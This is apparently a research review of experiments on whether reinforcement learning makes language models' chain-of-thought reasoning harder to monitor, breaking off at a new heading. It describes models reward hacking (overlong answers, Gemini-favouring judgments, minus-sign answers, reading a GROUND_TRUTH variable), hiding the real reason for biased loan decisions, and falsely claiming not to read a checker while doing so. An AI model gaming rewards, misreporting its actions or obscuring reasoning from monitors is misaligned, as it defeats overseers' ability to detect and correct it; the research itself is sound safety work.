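Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time, rewarding only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. The final values tended to follow the initial ones, with correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, so if the model's reasoning on a puzzle was vague before training, it was usually still vague afterwards.

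Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the puzzles where accuracy improved by less. The 50-point threshold is specific to this set of puzzles. On difficult competition maths, both measures rose with a 45-point gain in accuracy, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

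This is probably because the model could solve many of the puzzles without writing out any steps. On puzzles where its reasoning ended up scoring low on both measures, it was on average about 5 points less accurate than a version trained to answer immediately. Where its reasoning ended up scoring high on either measure, it was about 18 points more accurate than that version. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called Futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

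Outcome reward therefore favoured clear working in this experiment only where the working helped. On some geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross, and its answers depended on them. On matrix puzzles, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan. Results also varied with model size, as most puzzles ended with low scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter version, while sufficiency generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter version.

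### Rewarding clear reasoning as well

Yu and colleagues then added a process reward, which was a bonus for either sufficiency or causal importance on top of the usual score for the answer. Rewarding one property generally raised the other too, and final accuracy was about the same as with outcome reward alone.

A model could score well on sufficiency just by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers measured sufficiency again after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and still found an improvement. They also repeated the causal-importance run three times with new random seeds and got similar final accuracy. They didn't repeat the sufficiency run because of its cost.

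This result is the best evidence in these experiments against the selection claim. If opacity had been raising the model's success rate, accuracy should have stayed lower for as long as the bonus discouraged opacity. Instead, the model trained with the bonus was behind the outcome-only model at step 30 but roughly level with it by the end. Vague attempts may have had a brief advantage, or the bonus may have slowed learning by adding a second goal.

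In another experiment, clearer reasoning accompanied higher accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the team showed the model worked solutions, with the final answers removed, to eight puzzles on which both measures had fallen almost to zero. With 64 or more solutions per puzzle, both measures rose during training, and accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without the solutions. But the solutions also taught the model how to do the puzzles, so clearer reasoning can't explain all of the improvement in accuracy.

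The bonuses did not make the reasoning correct. Asked how many swaps would make a short string of 1s and 0s alternate, a model trained with the causal-importance bonus invented two lists of mostly three-digit numbers and answered 557. Nonsense like this can still influence the model's answer and lead a reader to the same one. The experiment shows that the model could produce reasoning that influenced its answers and that others could follow without losing accuracy, which is a weaker result than showing it could do the same with correct reasoning.

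### The accuracy cost of being checkable

An earlier experiment at OpenAI seemed to show a trade-off between legibility and accuracy. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths and rewarded only correct answers. The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer, because it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

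The researchers then paid contractors to judge, within 45 seconds, whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems that the model itself often got wrong. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Some of those errors may have come from the length of the solutions alone, because the time limit was so short.

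To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between two models, a large prover and a verifier pretrained with roughly a thousandth as much computing power. In each round they trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. The sneaky prover's solutions became training examples for the next verifier, so the same tricks were less likely to work again.

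After several rounds, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's. But the helpful prover had gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two provers' accuracies as 60% and 80%.

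The gap may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so it couldn't work out a solution first and then rewrite it clearly. The same set of parameters also had to learn both to be helpful and to be wrong on purpose, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round. The researchers also hadn't tuned every training setting thoroughly.

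Kim and Lee tested the first of these explanations by training one model to solve problems, then a second to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with its translator. A single model trained in a game like the original scored only 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so accuracy had little room to change. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model may also have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

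A translation explains why an answer is right, not how the solver found it, so the solver's own reasoning may be as hard to follow as before. The explanation is enough to check a maths answer. It is less useful to an overseer looking for the real reason behind an agent's decision, because the translator can replace a bad reason with one that sounds respectable.

### Evidence from larger models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied the trade-offs of legible reasoning in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They first trained it to give correct answers, with a penalty for longer reasoning. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and the team combined the two ratings. On graduate-level science questions, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 training steps.

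They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict than its other attempts at the same question did. After this second stage, the model recovered 56% of the lost rating and gave up only 20% of the tokens it had saved. If the loss had been proportional to the shortening, recovering 56% of it would have meant giving up 56% of the saved tokens. So on these questions, much of the lost clarity was not a necessary result of shorter reasoning. On competition maths, however, the model recovered 24% of the loss and gave up 28% of the saved tokens, which is about what length alone would predict. Accuracy on competition maths and on a broad set of exam questions held steady or improved.

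Comparisons between finished models look less favourable. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave the opening parts to two much weaker models and measured how often those models could then solve the problem. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness.

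One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The 12 models differ in size, training data and maker, so the correlation doesn't show that outcome reward made the more accurate ones harder to follow. What a very weak model can use is also only a rough guide to what a person could follow.

Comparing the same model before and after outcome training is more informative. *RFEval* (2026) changes a model's reasoning and checks whether the rest of the response stays consistent with it. In two model families, models did consistently worse on this test when outcome training followed fine-tuning on examples. In *FaithRL* (2026), ordinary outcome training did not meaningfully change the share of reasoning steps that passed a faithfulness test, but a reward that also depended on the steps produced a sustained rise. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites further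 studies in which training for reasoning weakened the link between a model's chain of thought and its answer.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the early gains that Xiong and colleagues measured. A model can become more willing to mention a hint while its answers come to depend less on its reasoning, and the attention patterns in their own models suggest that this happened.

### Drift or selection

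Most of these studies report only averages over whole runs and don't compare the rewards of legible and opaque attempts at the same question. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* comes closest to that comparison, but for length. Under the log-probability reward, longer attempts tended to earn less, and reasoning became shorter. A reward based on the plain probability showed no such correlation, and neither it nor a reward for correct answers alone shortened the reasoning in this way. The covariance formula predicts these results, which suggest that a plain correctness reward exerts little pressure towards terse reasoning.

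The experiments that restored legibility mostly support the drift explanation, that outcome reward only permits opaque strategies. Yu and colleagues made reasoning clearer without losing final accuracy, and Anwar and colleagues did the same in a model 40 times the size, though with somewhat more tokens. The main exception is the prover-verifier game, where accuracy fell. Kim and Lee's result suggests that much of that loss came from using the same text both to solve the problem and to make the solution easy to check.

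Some selection probably did occur in the original OpenAI run. Solving a problem in several ways helps catch mistakes, so it should earn more reward, but it also gives a hurried reader more to check. In Sober's terms, that would be selection *of* long, tiring solutions and selection *for* checking. This doesn't explain why the text later became unintelligible, which could be due to drift or to a further advantage that nobody measured.

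Most of these runs were short, which limits what they can show about drift. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of each puzzle in batches of 128, or about 160 batches per puzzle, and Xiong and colleagues' main runs lasted 800 steps. Suppose each update turned 0.01% of a model's remaining legible strategies opaque and nothing reversed the change. Under 2% of those strategies would become opaque in 160 updates and 8% in 800, which would be hard to detect, but 63% would in 10,000. Kirchner and colleagues' unintelligible solutions came from a checkpoint at 7,000 steps.

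Small models may also have to write out more of their reasoning, and the competition maths results suggest that this keeps it legible on harder tasks. A larger model might solve the same problems without writing out any reasoning, and outcome reward would then do no more to keep its reasoning legible than it did for Qwen2.5-3B on the matrix puzzles.

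## Experiments that reward something the task does not ask for

When a reward is misspecified, the behaviour that earns it may not appear in the prompt. An overseer reading the chain of thought can then learn about that behaviour only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to expect that it will. On this account, training in effect searches for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, so if cheating earns reward, thoughts about cheating should become more common. The models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw fit this account. But in several experiments with simpler forms of cheating, models learned to cheat and hardly wrote about it.

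### One prompt, two rewards

Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts. In each pair, the control model's reward matched the instructions, and the other model's reward was misspecified. They used three open models (NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss) and three tasks.

In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the misspecified reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In the judging task, the model had to divide one point fairly between two responses that people had liked equally, one by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. The misspecified reward was highest for giving Gemini 0.9. In the coding task, the prompt's stated goal was a program that passed every test, and the misspecified reward went to programs that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.

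A monitor read the instructions and the chain of thought but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. In tests that plant a hint in the prompt, a monitor can do well just by checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Here both models in a pair saw identical prompts, so the monitor had no such clue.

By the end of training, the models with misspecified rewards cheated in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts.

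The reasoning mostly still addressed the prompt, while the output followed the reward. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In the coding task, some chains of thought contained a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for bugs, but in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor did somewhat better on length and coding but hardly any better on judging, where the reasoning contained little for it to find.

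The models might have discussed the word limit only because the prompt stated it. When Yan and Hewitt removed the limit from the prompt and still rewarded long answers, the monitor did worse on two of the three models. It did better on the larger gpt-oss model, whose reasoning listed more topics to cover. The monitor can therefore fail even when the reward doesn't contradict the instructions.

Those lists of topics helped make the answers in the length task long. Yan and Hewitt gave the cheating models' chains of thought to the untrained starting models and had them write the answers. The untrained models then broke the word limit 85% to 93% of the time. An answer that covers a long outline runs long, so the reasoning steered the output in plain English, but the monitor often didn't recognise a long outline as cheating. Attempts with long outlines presumably earned more reward, so training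 would have favoured innocent-looking text without rewarding it for looking innocent.

Monitorability scores were low from early in training and stayed low as cheating increased, although the paper's title refers to monitorability degrading. Few of the models had ever described the cheating clearly, so the scores had little room to fall. This mostly supports the claim that outcome reward only permits opaque strategies, since the reward changed what the models produced but not what they reasoned about.

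The chains that shrank to "Output code" lost content. This happened in some runs but not in others that differed only in their random seeds, as we would expect from undirected drift. However, attempts that used all 8,192 allowed tokens received a reward of −1, so selection may have favoured shorter chains and contributed to the loss.

### Teaching a model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, puts a description of the reward in the prompt, because models discuss what is in their prompts. Developers don't need to know the flaw in advance. During an ordinary training run, they regularly save the model's attempts at 50 fixed questions, along with the rewards. They then show another language model the five questions on which rewards varied most and ask for eight guesses at what the reward favours. They keep the guess that most increases an untrained model's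 reward when they add it to the prompt. One such guess was "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality."

The developers then restart training from the original model and add the description to the prompt for half the attempts. They update the model as if the prompt had never included the description, so the model learns to bring up the reward unprompted. After this training, chains in the coding task included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

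Yan and Hewitt scored monitorability in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One score measures how well the monitor detects cheating in a particular attempt, and the other measures how well it identifies the reward used to train the model. The table shows averages over the three models, before and after the remedy.

| Task | Cheating rate | Score for spotting a cheating attempt | Score for identifying the reward |
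|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

Across the three tasks, the gains averaged 24 points on one score and 42 on the other, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The two scores differ most on coding because a program that fails all ten tests doesn't count as cheating, even if the model set out to write a bug. A monitor that correctly detects that intention loses points on the first score and gains them on the second.

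The remedy also caused false alarms. In the judging task, the inferred description of the fair reward called for a near tie "regardless of response quality". Control models learned to repeat this, and the monitor often wrongly flagged them as cheating.

Reward description training also tests the selection claim. If keeping quiet about the cheating had helped models earn reward, making them describe it should have reduced their cheating. The overall cheating rate fell from 87% to 79%, but nearly all of the drop came from the larger gpt-oss model on the length task, where the rate fell from 100% to 45%. Across the other eight combinations of model and task, the rate averaged 85% before and about 84% after. In most cases, then, describing the cheating put the models at little or no disadvantage.

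In the exception, reward may actually have favoured silence, perhaps because that model is less likely to break a word limit after writing that it is about to. The 120 training steps may also have been too few under the new procedure, in which the model learns from text it wrote in response to a different prompt.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed an earlier remedy in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before reinforcement learning, they train a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt influences it. As Yan and Hewitt point out, this requires developers to know what kind of cheating to expect. A developer with an accurate description of the reward could instead fix the reward, where that is possible.

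### A hidden rule for approving loans

A reward can also follow a rule that the prompt neither states nor directly contradicts. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary 2025 write-up by Andy Arditi and others, describes such a case. The team invented loan applicants, giving each an age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to judge whether each applicant was likely to repay $5,000. In the main experiment, they rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

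The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 44% of its responses, up from 43% before training, but usually only in a summary of the application.

The reasons the model did give changed with the applicant's nationality. The team wrote two applications from a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded income by $1,090, identical except for nationality. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern and recommended approval, but it called the American's a sign of financial strain and recommended rejection. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing them.

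The team also tried rules based on other attributes, including gender, age, education, occupation and net income. For each rule, they measured how often the model cited the deciding attribute to justify its recommendation. They also checked whether, before training, such justifications tended to accompany correct decisions. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often where this correlation was positive and less often where it was negative.

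The covariance formula predicts this when the trait is whether the model names the real reason. The formula also explains the nationality result, because training can't reinforce an explanation the model never gives.

Reward can favour leaving out the real reason for a decision. In one experiment, the rule was to approve only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. A model that openly considers net income will normally treat a surplus as a good sign, and so make the wrong decision. According to *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, attempts that ignored net income or played it down therefore tended to earn more reward. After training, the model's reasoning described surpluses as worryingly small and deficits as negligible. The automatic judge still counted this as citing net income, because it assessed each response separately and couldn't detect the inconsistency between them. The measured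 rates of honest explanation are therefore probably too high.

These results are some of the most direct evidence for selection against stating the real reason, but the effect was weak. By the end of training, the attribute determined nearly all of the model's decisions, while how often the model cited it had changed only modestly. Training also penalised moving away from the starting model, which may have limited the change. For nationality, the better explanation is that outcome reward only permitted the model's silence. Arditi et al. suggest that the silence may have come from the model's earlier training as a well-behaved chatbot, which may have discouraged it from openly basing decisions on nationality.

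It is harder to say whether the written reasoning affected the decision. In the forced-answer test described earlier, the model still followed the nationality rule most of the time without writing any reasoning. But the team then took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, which suggests that the model based its answer largely on the written reasoning.

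One commenter argued that both results are consistent with a model that decides based on nationality, writes an excuse, and then bases its recommendation on the excuse. The commenter expected that with more training or more varied tasks, the model would ignore the excuse and rely on nationality alone. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "likely to repay the loan", which already contains the recommendation. In a follow-up test, Arditi kept only the first half of each chain of thought and let the model write the rest, and only about 37% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model evidently used the nationality in the application again when it wrote the second half.

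### Intact reasoning and a changed answer

Models in other experiments also kept their usual reasoning and changed only the answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a checker that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to work through the problem as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. Asked how many ways a student could arrange seven books, one model reached 115,200 in its reasoning and answered −115,200. A monitor with 72 billion parameters had great difficulty telling these chains of thought from honest ones.

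In a coding version, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stopped writing a chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt's models had changed in similar ways, keeping their usual reasoning in some cases and almost none in others.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output, but that this isn't enough, because the information must also concern the property the monitor is looking for. The book calculation contains every digit of the answer but no information about the minus sign, which is the only part that matters for catching the cheating. In experiments, they also found that reasoning can stop revealing misbehaviour even when the reasoning itself is neither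 rewarded nor penalised.

A monitor can do better by testing the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at several points and made the model answer immediately. Honest attempts usually needed most of their reasoning to earn the reward, but a model that had learned the minus-sign trick gave negative answers from early on. On the maths problems, this method improved on the monitor's detection score by more than 65%. So a chain of thought can be opaque about cheating that is fairly easy to detect in other ways.

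A model can add a minus sign or favour Canadians without written reasoning, so these experiments provide little evidence about cheating that a model has to plan at length. Such cheating may be easier to spot in the chain of thought, but this is not guaranteed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer and a monitor reading it still failed.

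### The same reward with prompts instead of weights

All these experiments used reinforcement learning, which stores what it learns in the network's weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the flawed rewards but changed where the learning was stored. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with GEPA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and rewrites its system prompt, the instructions it reads before each task. A language model acting as the optimiser receives a batch of attempts with their rewards and proposes new instructions. If these raise the average reward on the same batch, GEPA keeps them as a candidate for further rewriting.

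The experiments tested three flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In the second, users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with those whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, a word game, the model had to list every possible flaw in its own solution. The grader read the list and tended to mark the solution down, so the model could score higher by admitting no flaws.

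System prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating in plain English. Models that cheated about as often after reinforcement learning were less likely to mention it in their chains of thought. The gap was largest in the word game, where the prompts disclosed the trick in up to 93% of cheating attempts, compared with about 1% for the chains of thought.

That comparison is partly circular, because three of the four versions of GEPA included an instruction to look for ways to cheat. Biddulph and Carroll therefore analysed the fourth version separately. Leaving out the instruction made almost no difference on the hinted questions. In the word game, the disclosure rate without it was 32%, still well above 1%. But only one run without the instruction had learned to cheat often in the word game, and only one in the setting with delusional users, so the evidence from those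 two settings is thin. They also estimate that using a different judge would raise the disclosure rate for frequently cheating models trained with reinforcement learning in the delusion setting from 45% to about 75%, although the rate for the prompts would still be higher.

Neither method rewarded clarity, so the difference in legibility can't come from the reward alone. It probably comes from who has to read the text. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without the model writing anything down, and how the model writes can change together with how it reads that writing. GEPA leaves the weights fixed, so only text the model already understands can change its behaviour. A private code would usually have no effect and earn no extra reward, so under GEPA outcome reward selects for at least some clarity.

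However, a prompt is not readable just because it is text. Biddulph and Carroll note that other methods, which search for prompts token by token or using gradients, find strings that work but look like gibberish. GEPA's prompts are readable partly because a language model writes them. Its optimisers also tended to write ordinary English, and a similar tendency keeps chains of thought readable early in training.

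Even readable prompts sometimes caused cheating indirectly. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In an early version of the word game, some prompts required every chain to be three words long and contain no weak links. When the model couldn't meet both requirements, it typically used a weak link and didn't mention the weakness. Outcome reward will therefore keep a clear instruction whose effect is unclear if that effect increases the reward.

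The prompts also contained instructions only for behaviour that had to change. In that early version, the model already rarely criticised its own answers, so the optimiser didn't need to add an instruction against doing so. Someone reading the finished prompt would have missed this form of cheating.

A practical advantage of legible prompts is that developers can edit them. In the word game, removing the instructions that caused cheating reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 47% to 25%. But that required telling the editor, another language model, what kind of cheating to look for. When the editor had only a general definition of cheating, the rate fell to just 43%, because it left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". It had no information that the users had asked for a critique.

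Prompts also tended to earn less reward than reinforcement learning, and in two of the three settings none fully matched it. This could mean that some of the highest-reward strategies are hard to put into words, which would support the selection claim. But part of the gap had other causes. For one type of hint, the user told the model not to stick to its previous answer, although the model was rewarded for sticking to it. Removing that sentence from the user's message raised one prompt's average reward from 0.69 to 0.87, so the strategy was easy to state, but the model had been following the user instead. In the word game, showing GEPA some answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning raised the average reward by 0.18, which suggests that GEPA had failed to find good strategies that it could express. Adding that model's chains of thought did not raise the reward further.

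## Experiments in which the reward reaches the reasoning itself

Outcome reward alone seldom produced clear selection against legible reasoning. Other researchers have introduced that selection by adding a reward or penalty that depends on the chain of thought. Their experiments show what happens to reasoning when the reward favours text that an overseer can't follow.

Let *f*(*a*) be the reward for the answer and *g*(*c*) the reward for the chain of thought, so that *r* = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*c*). Covariances add, so the pressure on legibility splits into two parts:

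Cov(*R*, *L*) = Cov(*f*, *L*) + Cov(*g*, *L*).

With outcome reward alone, the second part is zero. A reward on the reasoning can select against legibility even if legible and opaque attempts succeed equally often.

### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

In 2026 Max Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a reward on the reasoning will make it harder to monitor. They assume that the chain of thought starts out transparent and that the model does its difficult computation there. Under these assumptions, the reasoning reward shapes only the words in the chain of thought, while the output reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do the right work to reach a good answer.

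The two rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text forces the model to do computation that also improves its answers. Penalising flawed steps in a proof should work this way. They are orthogonal if some text both scores well and accurately describes the computation. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still write, in capitals, that it is about to cheat. They conflict if no accurate description of the computation would score well.

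Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on a task where a model tracks a series of coin flips to find the final state, while a monitor checks whether the reasoning is about coins. One reward penalised reasoning above a certain length. Suppose there are 20 flips and the model writes "The coin was heads, so now it's tails" for each, which takes 160 words. A limit of 200 words is orthogonal to the task, since the model can meet it without changing anything. A limit of 40 words leaves two words per flip. The model can't skip flips, because each state depends on the one before, so it has to shorten the wording to something like "H T T H". The letters still give the model the information it needs, but they don't show whether H and T stand for heads and tails or for something else. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* brevity, and selection *of* ambiguous text as a side effect.

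In the coin task and in a second task about planting backdoors in code, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which suggests that a model's habit of reasoning transparently is hard to train away. The framework depends on that habit, because its definition of "orthogonal" requires only that some transparent text scores well, not that training will find it. Developers also have to know what computation earns the output reward, which is easy for coin flips and much harder for a long coding task.

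Penalising visible signs of bad intent is a typical conflict. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that such a penalty can teach a model to hide the intent while continuing to misbehave. Without the penalty, their monitor caught nearly every case of cheating from the reasoning alone. That is far better than the 18% in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, perhaps because tampering with a set of tests takes more planning than writing an overlong answer.

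### Length penalties

Developers have a reason to shorten reasoning because every token costs money. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) lists length penalties as one reason to expect monitorability to decline, but the evidence so far is mixed.

In the broadest test, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open reasoning models on competition maths with three kinds of length pressure. A hard cap cut off each attempt at a fixed length before it was scored. A target gave the model a length in the prompt and deducted points for going over or under it. A relative reward gave correct attempts more points if they were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

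They then measured monitorability much as Xiong and colleagues had, by adding misleading influences to test questions. When the influence was the user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with chains of thought up to 70% shorter. When the influence was a line in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer, most models' scores dropped by 0.1 or less. But all three models with a target of 512 tokens dropped by more than 0.2, one of them from 0.87 to 0.62.

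Lack of space doesn't explain those larger losses. One model trained with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than one trained with a hard cap, but scored 0.49 to the other's 0.83. The amount by which training had shortened a model's reasoning, relative to its original length, predicted the losses better than the length itself. The training problems were ordinary maths, so the reward can't have directly favoured hiding a colleague's opinion. More likely, the models learned to leave things out of their reasoning on maths problems and then did the same on medical ones.

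The models left out the influence of the misleading line in different ways. One more often failed to mention the line at all, and the monitor judged that it had ignored the line in 40% of responses, up from 6%. Another still mentioned the line but increasingly presented it as confirming its own conclusion, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A reader would have no reason to think that the colleagues' opinion had determined the answer.

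Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps another model predict answers to similar questions. If the other model is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, it has gained 12 of a possible 40 points, so the score is 30%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and length pressure, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Even a clear explanation can't be used to predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Before training, one model in a diabetes task said yes to every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no to nearly everyone else. After training, it still named glucose as the main factor but followed it much less reliably, and its score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

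Shorter reasoning can even be more forthcoming. For *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), Luc Feron and a co-author trained two small models on maths with the reward

*R* = accuracy × (1 − α σ(*z*)),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt is longer than the average correct attempt at that problem, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct attempt of average length earns 0.80, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.89. The more training shortened the reasoning, the more often the models admitted that a planted hint had determined their answer. About 59% of the increase remained after allowing for the fact that shorter attempts were more candid to begin with. An earlier paper had reached the opposite conclusion, but it searched for words such as "professor", which also appear when a model mentions a hint only to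 dismiss it.

The penalty did encourage shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had skimmed the text paragraph by paragraph. Each model made 100 attempts, so the difference could be partly luck.

The framework explains some of this pattern. Admitting to using a hint takes one sentence, so a moderate length penalty needn't conflict with it. The conflict should be worse when an overseer needs to see every step, as in the coin task or a complicated diagnosis.

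### How pressure on outputs spreads to the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows that a penalty on outputs can reach the reasoning by two routes. Scoring only the output is a natural precaution if scoring the reasoning is risky, but it is therefore not enough.

One way the reward can reach the reasoning is through generalisation. The same network produces the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. In the Chinese-reasoning experiment, a habit rewarded on one type of question similarly spread to another.

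The other route works through the reward. Later text depends on earlier text, so a model that mentions something in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in its output. Suppose a word appears in 60% of outputs when the chain of thought contains it and in 20% when it doesn't, and each output that contains it loses 1 point. Attempts with the word in their reasoning then lose 0.6 points on average, and the others lose 0.2. Training therefore discourages the word in the reasoning, even though only the output is scored.

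An earlier research note, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), gives examples from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one task the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and the researchers penalised the word "detector" in its outputs. In some runs the word also disappeared from the reasoning. In another task the model could succeed only by cheating, either by reading the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH in the checking program or by altering the program. Penalising the phrase "ground truth" in outputs almost eliminated it from the reasoning, but the model kept reading the answer from the variable and succeeded as often as before.

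Dropping a phrase is a mild form of opacity, since a model can describe the same act in other words. The researchers therefore replaced the penalty on specific wording with an AI judge that read the model's explanations and penalised any talk of reading the checking program. Such talk became less common in the reasoning too. In most attempts, the model claimed it couldn't read the program but read it in the same turn. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, but this drop may be temporary. When the researchers extended one run from 10,000 attempts to 40,000, the model reached an 87% success rate, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, and mentioned reading the program even less.

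The note also tested a remedy for the generalisation route: having one model write the reasoning and a separate model write the output. This sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. We would expect this if the second route was still open, since the model that wrote the reasoning still received more reward when the other model's output avoided the word. One way to close that route would be to apply the output penalty only to the output's tokens, while still applying the task reward to both the reasoning and the output. The conference paper introduces a mitigation for each route and reports that together they improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

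An outcome reward always acts as a score on the reasoning too, even when developers calculate it from the outcome alone. For a given chain of thought *c*, let *V*(*c*) be the average reward of the answers the model would go on to give. Averaged over those answers, the update to *c* has strength *V*(*c*) − *b*, where *b* is the baseline. If the reward depends on how the output looks to a judge, *V* is high for reasoning that leads to a good impression, and openly discussing a problem may then be a disadvantage.

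### When opacity pays but training can't find it

Rewarding a model for opaque reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will be useful. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025), a small model rewarded for unreadable reasoning did not learn any that also helped it reach correct answers.

If a model's unreadable attempts contain no useful reasoning, training has no useful unreadable reasoning to reinforce. Rewarding unreadability will then make the model write more nonsense, while rewarding correctness will pull it back towards ordinary, readable reasoning. Leaving out a word or a motive is much easier to discover by chance, because a model can do it by writing less. This probably explains why the penalties on outputs took effect so readily. The difficulty of finding useful unreadable reasoning also weakens the case that outcome reward alone will soon produce a private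 code, since outcome reward doesn't even reward unreadability.

The failure may not occur in larger models. The researcher cautions that better incentives, a better starting point or much more computation might have changed the result. One commenter guessed that useful unreadable reasoning would need a model 10 to 1,000 times larger.

### Training for monitorability

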